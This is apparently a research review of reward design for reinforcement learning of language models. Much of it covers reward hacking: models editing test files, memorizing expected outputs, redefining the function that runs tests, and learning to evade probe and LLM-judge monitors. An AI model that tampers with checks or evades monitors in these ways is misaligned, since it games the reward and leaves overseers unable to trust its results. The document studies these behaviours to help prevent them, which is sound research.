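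A designer with unreliable labels and a weak model should improve the model before starting RL. More RL steps are unlikely to help once the training reward has levelled off and test scores have stopped rising.

### Controls for testing a reward design

These results make it risky to judge a reward design by how much one strong model improves. Training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 78.5%. Training with random rewards raised it to 70.8%, and adding one sentence, without any training, raised it to 64.4%. A new reward that raised this model's score by 20 points might therefore be no better than a random one.

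A fair test therefore needs a run with random rewards on the same model, with the same prompts and number of steps. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al.) recommends such runs as diagnostic controls. A run that rewards only format is also useful, because it shows how much of the gain comes from the model writing answers that the scorer can read. Researchers should repeat the random-reward runs, since the score in a single run can rise or fall by chance.

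Researchers also have to measure the starting score fairly, using the best prompt they can find for the model before RL training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat template, a fixed wrapper around each prompt, greatly lowered the scores of Qwen models that had not been trained on it. Much of the apparent gain from RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it could reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers with official or standardized evaluations and found discrepancies.

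Testing several model families shows whether a gain depends on behavior specific to one model. At least one model should be weak at the task, and the report should give each model's pass@k before RL. Some test problems should be newer than every model, and some of these should be easy enough that the models sometimes solve them. Otherwise, failure on new problems could mean either that earlier gains came from leakage or that the new problems were too hard. Runs should also be long enough to reveal a late collapse like the one under majority voting.

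Comparisons between two rewards on the same model are safer, because both runs benefit from the same existing habits. They can still mislead if those habits account for most of the improvement, since the two rewards will then look alike. Li and colleagues found almost no difference between binary and pass-rate rewards on three models, all Qwen models or derived from one. A run with random rewards would show whether the models learned equally well from both rewards or learned little from either.

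## Do more capable models game flawed rewards more?

A more capable model is more likely to find a flaw in its reward, but it has less to gain from exploiting it. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and some shortcut always earns 1. A model that solves the task honestly 30% of the time gains 0.7 per answer on average by taking the shortcut, while one that solves it 90% of the time gains only 0.1.

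Let q be the share of answers in which a model takes the shortcut, and p its success rate in all the others. The average reward is q + (1 − q)p, and the shortcut beats it by (1 − q)(1 − p). As long as q is small, the average push towards the shortcut is therefore about

q(1 − p)

The stronger model in the example has to find the shortcut seven times as often as the weaker one to get the same push toward it. If the weaker model finds it once in 10,000 answers and the stronger one once in 100, the push is about 14 times larger for the stronger model. These figures leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which reduces the factor of seven to about 4.6 in large groups.

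A model with an average success rate of 90% may still never solve some problems. The shortcut gains a full point on those, however well the model does on the others. Developers also tend to give stronger models harder problems, as Zeng and colleagues did when they matched difficulty to each model. In practice, p may not rise with capability at all.

The incentive alone can make a weak model game its reward, as the bonus for running Lua programs did in *Agnostics*. The experiments below vary the size or strength of the model, but they don't all measure the same thing. "More gaming" can mean that a model starts earlier, games the reward more often, or loses more of the true reward.

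### Larger networks trained from scratch

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. The agents were small neural networks rather than language models, and they learned everything from the reward. The team wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

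With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents ended up with a lower true reward. In four of those cases, the drop was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp. The highway traffic then moved faster, which raised the average speed, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car never arrived.

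Other kinds of capability mattered besides size. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying was among the four harmless ones in the comparison of model sizes. But with longer training on it, the proxy and true rewards both rose at first, and then the true reward fell.

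In another Riverraid experiment, by contrast, greater capability raised both the proxy reward and the true reward. The proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points along the way. A few agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

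Since the team designed the flaws, five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards go wrong. The networks also had to discover every strategy during training, whereas a language model may know from pretraining what a test file is and how to change one. But for both kinds of model, if a strategy appears only above a certain capability, pilot runs with weaker models can show both rewards rising together and give no sign that they will diverge in stronger ones.

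### Policies trained on learned judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that a language model's size made almost no difference to how much it gamed a flawed reward. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters on human-written answers, then trained both against the same small reward model. A much larger reward model supplied the true reward in place of human judgement. As is usual with an imperfect reward model, the true reward rose and then fell, while the small model's reward kept rising.

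The team measured progress by KL divergence, which is how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. Both policies reached their highest true reward at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and true reward, which measures how much of the apparent progress is false, was also almost the same. The 6B policy improved less because it started out better. A second pair of runs, with a reward model 250 times larger, gave similar results.

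In RL, the true reward in these experiments followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the true reward has risen by βd*. If two policies peak at the same distance, they have the same ratio α/β. If one of them also gains less, both of its constants are smaller by the same factor. On this formula, then, the larger policy's true reward follows a flatter version of the same curve and turns down at the same point.

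(A footnote in the paper mentions internal findings that contradict one of its results. That result concerns how much data reward models of different sizes need, not the size of the policy.)

Size may have mattered so little because this kind of gaming takes no particular skill. Gao and colleagues describe a simple case in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent random noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, on average only half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. The other half is noise, which a policy picks up by moving towards high scores, without finding or understanding a specific flaw. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since the true reward would never fall in this simple case. The experiment also covered only two policy sizes, one five times as large as the other.

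Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a difference between policy sizes, but only with one kind of judge. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, another language model acted as judge and picked the better one, and the update made the preferred story more likely relative to the other. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. The ratings of a separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit users' votes, stood in for the true reward.

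Larger policies reached higher ratings with the verdict-only judge, but with the reasoning judge they reached their best rating much earlier and then got worse. The table gives the results for judges with 4 billion parameters. Its last column shows how much higher the policy's best rating was with the verdict-only judge, with 95% intervals.

| Policy | Best rating with the reasoning judge | Advantage of the verdict-only judge |
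|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | near the end (about step 460) | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | near the end | +113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | about step 320 | +135 (49 to 241) |
| 8B | about step 130 | +302 (158 to 573) |

These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a 302-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons. The choice of judge had little effect on the smallest policy but a large effect on the largest. The reasoning judge was also more accurate than the other judge on a fixed set of human-written stories, so that test did not reveal the problem.

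After the peak, the 4B policy improved according to the reasoning judge that rewarded it but got worse according to the outside reference judge. In a separate set of ratings, the reasoning judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 502.

This result is consistent with larger policies finding a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues don't claim to have shown that. A larger policy might instead learn faster and reach the same turning point in fewer steps. That would also reconcile the finding with the 2022 result, which was based on distance from the starting policy instead of training steps. The story-writing runs can't show which explanation is right, because the surviving records of their divergence went through smoothing and other processing that nobody can fully reconstruct.

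The ratings are also uncertain, because each curve comes from a single run and the intervals in the table don't include differences between runs. The 4B policy's rating dropped from 577 to 502 in the last ten steps, so the exact position of a peak means little, although the difference between steps 130 and 320 is large.

The good results with the verdict-only judge may also hide some gaming. The reference judge was a verdict-only Qwen3 model, and the judges used in training had learned from its labels, so they may share its weaknesses. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line, and the reference judge still rated them highly. When a different language model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it picked the ones from training with the verdict-only judge in only 42 of 80 cases.

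### Programs that pass without solving the task

Unlike flawed judges, flawed tests often require a model to take a specific, deliberate step to exploit them. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming-contest problems with three known loopholes in the test program. The training reward was the pass rate on these flawed tests, and the true reward was the pass rate on a complete and secure set. They counted an answer as gaming if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests and less than 10% of the complete ones.

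The team also measured whether a model understood the loopholes. They showed it programs that pass the flawed tests without solving the task and asked whether each program was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The understanding score in the table is the share of programs for which all three replies scored at least 4.

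| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Understanding score | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7B | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 14B | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Beigi and colleagues list a 32B model among those they trained, but they don't give its gaming rate in the text. The reported rates show a large rise between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a smaller one after that, but they don't show whether the trend continues.

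The difference between the 7B and 14B scores may not be due to size alone. The 7B scores match those the paper gives elsewhere for a Qwen model without instruction tuning, while the 14B model was instruction-tuned. The instruction-tuned 7B version scored 0.74 on understanding, close to the 14B model's 0.78.

The low rate at 1.5B could also be partly because training ended too soon. All the models had the same training budget, and even the 14B model didn't game the tests regularly until about step 164, shortly before the end. If a smaller model needed somewhat longer, training would have ended before it began gaming them regularly.

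In the 14B run, understanding came before gaming. The model began to judge reliably whether programs were correct around step 27, to predict what the tests would accept around step 47, and to explain the loopholes around step 103. Its true pass rate peaked at 49% at about the same time, so correct solutions still left much of the reward unearned. By the end, the model passed 86% of the flawed tests and only 12% of the complete ones.

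The order of events doesn't prove that understanding causes gaming, since both increased during training. For better evidence, the team located and removed patterns in the network's internal activity that accompanied the three kinds of understanding. The gaming rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming fell only from 61% to 59%. However, more answers failed even the flawed tests, so the model didn't return to honest solutions.

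Understanding a loophole doesn't always lead a model to use it. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest understanding score, 0.82, but a gaming rate of only 0.48. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the gaming.

A model also retains what it has learned about a loophole when the reward changes. Partway through the 14B run, the team switched a copy of the model to the true reward. Gaming fell from 40% to 3% of answers, but the understanding score stayed above 0.7. After 80 steps, the team restored the flawed reward, and the model returned to a gaming rate of 25% in 22 steps. Reaching that rate had taken 164 steps the first time, mostly because the model had to find the flaw.

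### Models that have already seen the trick

If the main obstacle to gaming a reward is finding its flaw, showing a model how to exploit the flaw beforehand should increase gaming more than making the model larger. The results of *Countdown-Code*, in which a model can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the files that define and check it, mostly support this prediction.

The study first trained eight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by RL alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to game the tests, and both began when their honest performance stopped improving. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though they could have used the same loophole. Size didn't determine which models gamed the tests, since the 3B model did and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the same series, did not.

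The team then added a step before RL, fine-tuning the models on about 15,600 answers by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They kept every answer that passed the tests, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of those answers (fewer than 200) had passed by tampering, which o4-mini occasionally did when it couldn't find a solution.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never tampered, but several began to within 100 steps of RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached gaming rates of 80–90% during training and over 96% in the final test. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

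The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also show that a model can game a reward for a small gain. When the team removed the tampered answers before fine-tuning, it learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles honestly. The shortcut therefore added only about 0.22 reward per answer, yet the model fine-tuned on the tampered answers almost entirely stopped solving puzzles honestly. A high honest success rate does little to prevent gaming once a model produces the shortcut often enough for RL to reinforce it.

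The paper concludes that smaller models are more resistant, but the models were not all trained the same way. Training updated all the parameters of the 3B and 4B models, while the 7B and 8B models were trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. The difference in resistance could come from the training method as well as from size.

Small models also became much less resistant when tampering made up a larger share of the examples. The team fine-tuned three 3B models on sets of 2,000 answers, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed tampering. Llama-3.2-3B reached a gaming rate of about 80% with all three sets. The 5% set contained only 100 examples of tampering, fewer than in the first experiment, so the share seems to matter more than the number. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with the 5% set and around 50% with the other two.

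The habit also spread to other tasks. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the team measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, for example by copying expected outputs into the program. SFT and RL on the puzzles raised this share from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and to 17% for Qwen3-8B. The two models are about the same size and had the same SFT and RL, so something else in their background must account for the difference.

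### Being able to game a reward and being inclined to

A model may fail to game a reward because it can't find the flaw or because it rarely tries. *Investigating reward hacking*, from EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, describes experiments that distinguish between these explanations. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole, and added hints to the problem descriptions so that models could find the loopholes.

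The team first tried to use RL to get models to game the tests, mainly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. In many variations of the set-up, the models learned to do this very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes. The small amount of apparent gaming included many honest attempts with bugs that the tests had missed.

They then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, did equally well, each finding about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25%, but Qwen 3 32B exploited less than 5%.

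A model still needs enough ability to find a loophole before it can exploit one. Qwen 3 4B failed to find many kinds of loophole, and Llama models were much worse than Qwen models at finding them when asked. Among models that can find loopholes, how often they game a test seems to depend heavily on their earlier training.

It is less clear why the 14B model in these experiments resisted gaming when a 14B model of the previous generation gamed the reward in 65% of its answers in Beigi and colleagues' experiments. The number of loopholes could be part of the reason. A trick that works on every problem earns a reward every time the model tries it. If each of 26 tricks works only on its own equal share of the problems, it can earn a reward on only about 4% of them. RL then has far fewer chances to reinforce each trick, and the model has to learn to look for flaws in general. EleutherAI similarly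 suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to game from one problem to another.

### Comparing finished models

Researchers can also give the same tasks to models that companies have already trained. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The "reward hacking gap" is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

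Stronger models, as judged by MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates. This is only weak evidence against the idea that capability leads to more gaming, because the gap mainly measures how badly the finished software works. Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden pass rate. Any model that is worse at building large programs will have a larger gap, whether or not it tries to game anything.

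Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from software whose parts worked separately but not together, and weaker models produced more of it. The result is good evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of weaker models' work more than that of stronger models, but it provides little evidence about which models are more likely to cheat.

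The most blatant exploit came from one of the strongest agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. Asked for a compiler, it produced a program that had memorized the expected results of the visible tests, and which passed 97% of those tests but none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version passed more of the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler. No training took place, but this selection worked like a flawed reward, and the fake led by 44 points because writing a real compiler was so hard.

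The gap also grew with task size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. People tend to give stronger models larger projects, so a smaller gap on a fixed set of tasks may not mean a smaller gap in practice.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counted specific kinds of exploit, such as reading answers from leftover files or skipping required steps. The tasks have several stages and can all be solved honestly. Among 13 models from four companies, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

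The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and pretraining. V3 was then trained mainly with SFT, whereas R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL. The exploit rate was 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. Each model faced 180 tasks, 40 of them single and 140 grouped into 35 chains, so the rates match 1 and 25 exploits. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the dependence between tasks in a chain.

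The cause is less certain. RL may have taught R1-Zero to look for shortcuts, or made it better at finding them. V3's fine-tuning may also have discouraged exploits that R1-Zero never learned to avoid. Thaman calls this an observational comparison because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining.

Comparing the same model on different tasks avoids that problem. Models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. In chains of five tasks, the exploit rate averaged 2.3% for small, simple tasks and 8.1% for demanding ones. Both results fit the idea that a model games rewards more when honest work is less likely to succeed, although harder tasks may also offer more opportunities for exploits.

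Comparisons between finished models can't isolate the effect of capability. The models differ in pretraining data, in safety training and in the rewards that shaped them, and companies rarely publish the flaws in those rewards. Stronger models also have less need to cheat on a fixed set of tasks. The measured rate of cheating also depends on which solutions are counted. *Countdown-Code* looked only at solutions that passed the visible tests, because a model too weak to pass any would otherwise appear perfectly honest.

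The training experiments control more of these factors, since their models faced the same flawed reward. But stronger models usually differed from weaker ones both in how easily they could find the flaw and in how much they could gain from it. None of the teams adjusted the difficulty of the problems so that weak and strong models solved them honestly at the same rate, which would have isolated the effect of finding the flaw.

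## How can a reward be informative and still hard to game?

Partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from, but it also rewards answers that don't do the task. A designer can limit the damage by keeping total partial credit below the reward for a correct answer, and by making shortcuts to a full score harder to find or less rewarding.

### Partial credit with a ceiling

In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Tao, Kulikov and colleagues combined two scorers of mathematics answers that make opposite mistakes. One is a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the known one. On 750 answers to problems with awkward answer formats, their best verifier accepted no wrong answers but rejected almost a third of the right ones. The other is a reward model, which accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones at the lowest score threshold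 they tried. Their method, HERO, uses the verifier to separate right answers from wrong ones and the reward model to rank the answers within each group.

HERO first splits each group by the verifier's verdict. It then computes each answer's position m within its class, from 0 for the lowest reward-model score to 1 for the highest. The reward is

−α + 2αm for a wrong answer, and

1 − β + 2βm for a right one.

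With α = β = 0.05, the setting for problems with easily checked answers, wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Here is an example with four answers:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's verdict | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Reward-model score | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Advantage from the reward model alone | +1.07 | 0 | +0.53 | −1.60 |
| HERO reward | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
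| Advantage under HERO | +1.09 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |

The reward model scores C above B, although C is wrong and B is right, so training on its scores alone would make C more likely. HERO makes C less likely and B more likely, but still gives a higher reward to A than to B, and to C than to D.

Finally, HERO gives more weight to prompts whose reward-model scores vary more. The weight rises smoothly from 0.4 to 3.0 as the standard deviation of the scores passes its running average. In the example the standard deviation is 1.87, so if the running average were 1.5, the weight would be about 2.75. As the formula is written, the weight multiplies every reward in the group, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel it. The weighting can only matter if training skips that division or applies the weight afterwards. Tao and colleagues report that weighting raised the average on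 easily checked tests from 60.8% to 62.0% and the score on 250 hard-to-check problems from 69.4% to 73.2%, though the second gain is within the sampling error.

The same division limits HERO's protection. Suppose the verifier rejects all four answers and the reward model scores them 5, 4, 3 and 1. HERO's rewards differ by at most 0.1, but normalization turns them into advantages of +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52, the same as the raw scores would have given. The ceiling therefore works only in groups that contain a right answer. A weak model would learn mainly from the reward model, because most of its groups contain no right answer.

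Using a reward model is risky because a policy can game it. When Tao and colleagues trained a policy on hard-to-check problems using only the reward model, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to practically zero.

### Do weaker models gain more from HERO?

Tao and colleagues tried HERO on Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, both after a short round of SFT. OctoThinker is twice as large but much weaker, starting at 33.3% on easily checked tests and 27.0% on hard-to-check ones, compared with 48.2% and 47.1% for Qwen. The table gives average scores after training, in percent, with easily checked tests before the slash and hard-to-check ones after it.

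| Model and training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen, hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker, easy to check | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker, hard to check | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
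| OctoThinker, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO came first in all twelve comparisons, but the weaker model didn't consistently gain more. Its average gain over the verifier alone was 4.6 points, compared with 5.4 for Qwen, and it gained more than Qwen in only two of the six pairs. The comparison is also rough, because OctoThinker trained with groups of 16 and a limit of 4,096 tokens, and Qwen with groups of 8 and 8,192 tokens. (Two of Qwen's reward-model runs have identical scores on all four easily checked tests, which suggests a copying error.)

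The result depends heavily on how the two scores are combined. When they were added with fixed weights, Qwen scored between 55.9% and 58.7% on the easily checked tests, no real improvement over the verifier alone. When only the answers the verifier marked wrong were graded, Qwen scored 61.4%, achieving most of HERO's gain. Some of those answers may have been correct, so the gain doesn't show how useful partial credit is for real failures.

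### What a ceiling costs, and a stricter gate

Even bounded partial credit weakens the signal from correct answers slightly. *Physics-R1* (2026), which recommends a binary reward for physics problems, gives a formula for this. If bonuses are spread evenly between 0 and Δ, the average advantage of a correct answer is about

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p) + Δ²/12)

For p = 0.05 and the paper's Δ of 0.45, this is 14% less than under a binary reward. With HERO's range of 0.1, the reduction is under 1%. This is a good reason to keep the range narrow, although the formula applies only to groups with both right and wrong answers.

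A designer can also multiply a second score by the verifier's result, so that a wrong answer always gets a reward of 0. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) does this with a discriminator, a model that scores how closely an answer resembles human work. If a program passes the tests by tampering and the discriminator gives it 0, the product is 0, whereas the sum would be 1. In the paper's experiments, multiplication made training much more resistant to gaming on a countdown puzzle with hackable tests, where the discriminator could easily detect tampering, but it made little difference on bug fixing. Multiplication can't help a model that always fails, since every answer then gets a reward of 0.

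### Penalties for tampering

*Countdown-Code* tested several remedies for gaming on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT on examples that included some tampering. One remedy reduced the reward for tampering from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. A simple file comparison could detect the tampering, because gaming this task means editing a file. The penalties brought gaming below 20%, and honest performance kept improving.

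Instructions in the prompt also reduced gaming but hurt honest performance more. A strict ban on changing the tests drove honest success to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. Inoculation prompting tells the model to use the loophole during training, then drops that instruction at test time. It nearly eliminated gaming at test time, but honest success fell early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the tampered examples before SFT preserved honest performance best.

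The weaker the model, the larger the penalty needed to make tampering less rewarding than honest attempts. If tampering always works and earns 1 − f after a penalty of f, honest attempts earn more only when their success rate exceeds 1 − f. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could learn to solve about 78% of the puzzles, so honest attempts could earn slightly more than tampering even under the smallest penalty. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, tampering would earn 25 times as much as honest attempts even under the largest penalty. If the detector is reliable, the penalty should therefore reduce the reward for tampering to zero or below.

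### Monitors that models learn to evade

Most kinds of gaming are harder to detect than an edited file. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested imperfect monitors on Qwen3-4B, with ten runs per setting. On each programming problem, the model earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests, which it could also do by redefining the function that ran them. Nothing in the prompt or earlier training encouraged this, yet without a monitor the model ended up gaming the reward in all ten runs.

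The monitors were a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reads the model's answers. With a simple penalty for flagged answers, the model still gamed the reward in most runs. Honest performance ended slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe, both well below that of a model trained without the loophole.

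The model learned to evade both monitors, the probe and the judge. It first used forms of gaming that the probe had missed from the start, and later its internal activations also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. With the judge, 29% of the gamed answers had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a monitor. Features like this correlated very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so they probably explain little of the evasion.

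A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, but made their mistakes at random, did at least as well as the real ones, because random mistakes leave no pattern for the model to learn. Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the trained model solved 19.4% of test problems with the strongest judge and 12.7% with the Qwen judge.

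The reward values also show how good a monitor has to be. Let a be its accuracy on both honest and gamed answers, p the honest success rate, and w the penalty as a multiple of the reward for passing. If gaming always passes the tests, honest work earns more on average when

a > 1/2 + (1 − p) / 2w

When gaming began to increase sharply in these runs, the model solved about 35% of the problems honestly. With w = 1, a monitor would then need to be more than 82.5% accurate for honest attempts to earn more than gaming. At 90% accuracy, gaming earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

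A larger penalty lowers the accuracy the monitor needs but encourages the model to evade it. Light penalties didn't stop the gaming. The heaviest penalties were proportional to the monitor's score and went up to twice the reward for passing. With these, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers. Removing answers flagged by the probe from training, instead of penalizing them, stopped the shift in activations but let through the gaming that the probe missed. Removing answers flagged by the judge didn't help.

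Easier problems helped even without a monitor. When Wong and colleagues raised the starting success rate from 20% to 49% by adding easier problems, the model gamed the reward in six of ten unmonitored runs instead of all ten. That difference could be due to chance, but gaming also began about 70 steps later on average, which is stronger evidence. The experiment changed the honest success rate without changing the model or the loophole, so it supports the idea that models game rewards more when honest work yields less reward. A separate test with dense rewards gave no clear result.

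The team then combined its improvements, including more sensitive monitors and easier problems, in two other tasks. In a medical task that rewarded the model for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, the improved monitors reduced gaming by 22 to 23 points, to the level of a model trained without the flaw. The probe reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, while the judge did not measurably reduce it. In a task that rewarded biographies for containing many facts, the judge reduced invented facts by 86 points but the probe by only 9. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed gaming without affecting performance. They tested only one small model, and larger ones may be better at evading monitors.

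### Closing the loopholes

A test environment that makes gaming impossible doesn't need to detect it. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares ordinary test environments with hardened ones. In one ordinary environment, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file. It found a leftover index containing the answers and copied them in two steps, while an honest solution takes about eight. After Thaman removed the index, o3 solved the task honestly.

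| Defence | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names and codes | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| No access to unneeded files | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the agent's reach, with strict rules for output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If the four defences worked independently, together they would leave a rate of 1.3%, so they overlap little. The success rate was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after, a difference well within the error. Hardening therefore barely reduced honest performance, whereas most of the monitors reduced it a lot.

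However, these were finished models, and RL gives a policy far more chances to find the remaining exploits. In a training step with 512 programs, an exploit rate of 0.8% means about four exploits. If they earn full marks, they have little effect on a model that also produces 300 legitimate solutions per step, but they could dominate the training of a model that produces only five.

### One coding task, two models

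Suppose a designer wants to train two models on the same programming problems, in groups of eight, with 64 problems per step. One model succeeds on 1% of its attempts and the other on 60%. For simplicity, assume that each model's success rate is the same on every problem. The formula for mixed groups, 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, gives:

| | 1% model | 60% model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs per step | 5 of 512 | 307 of 512 |
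| Groups with no correct program | 92% | 0.1% |
| Groups with only correct programs | 0% | 1.7% |
| Mixed groups | 5 of 64 | 63 of 64 |

Under a binary reward, the 60% model learns something from almost every problem. In a typical group, five programs are correct and get an advantage of +0.77 each, while the three failures get −1.29 each. The 1% model learns nothing from 59 of the 64 problems. For each of the other five, usually only one program succeeds, so the whole update depends on a few programs, some of which may have passed by a trick.

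The 60% model should therefore get a binary reward. Partial credit brought no benefit in Li and colleagues' experiments with models that could already solve some of the problems. With a binary reward, the model may still learn to write programs that pass the tests without solving the problem. To guard against this, the designer should keep the grader and its files out of the model's reach, use tests that the model can't see, and give no reward when tampering is detected.

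For the 1% model, the designer should first look for easier problems that need the same methods, or for example solutions to use in SFT. Both have made a binary reward usable in experiments. If neither is available, a staged reward is the best remaining choice. A program that passes every test earns 1, and any other program earns

0.1 × max(0, (c − b) / (1 − b))

where c is the share of tests it passes and b is the largest share that a trivial program passes, such as one that always prints "yes". If b is 50%, a program that passes 80% of the tests earns 0.06, and the trivial one earns nothing.

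The 0.1 ceiling on partial credit ensures that failed programs get a negative advantage in any group with at least one success. This holds for a group of G programs as long as partial credit stays below 1/(G − 1), or 0.14 for groups of eight. For example, a group might have one correct program, three near misses that pass 80% of the tests, and four programs that pass none. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the near misses get +0.87 each, which adds up to almost twice the correct program's +1.34. If their credit is 0.06 instead, they each get −0.27 and the correct program gets +2.64. In groups without a success, the ceiling has no effect under GRPO because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. An algorithm that doesn't, such as RLOO, therefore suits this reward better.

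With this reward, the model may instead settle on a wrong method that passes many tests. Subtracting b removes the reward for trivial programs but not for a method that is merely too slow. A penalty based on a monitor would be a poor safeguard for this model because, by the inequality above, a penalty equal to the full reward would require the monitor to be more than 99.5% accurate, compared with 70% for the 60% model. Closing the loopholes therefore matters even more when the model is weak.

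### What to measure and when to change the reward

The designer should log the shares of all-failed and all-passed groups, as Verma recommends. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) includes such a measurement for groups of eight under a binary reward. With partial credit, rewards can differ within every group even if the model never solves anything, so the designer should still count only full passes and not rely only on the spread of the training reward.

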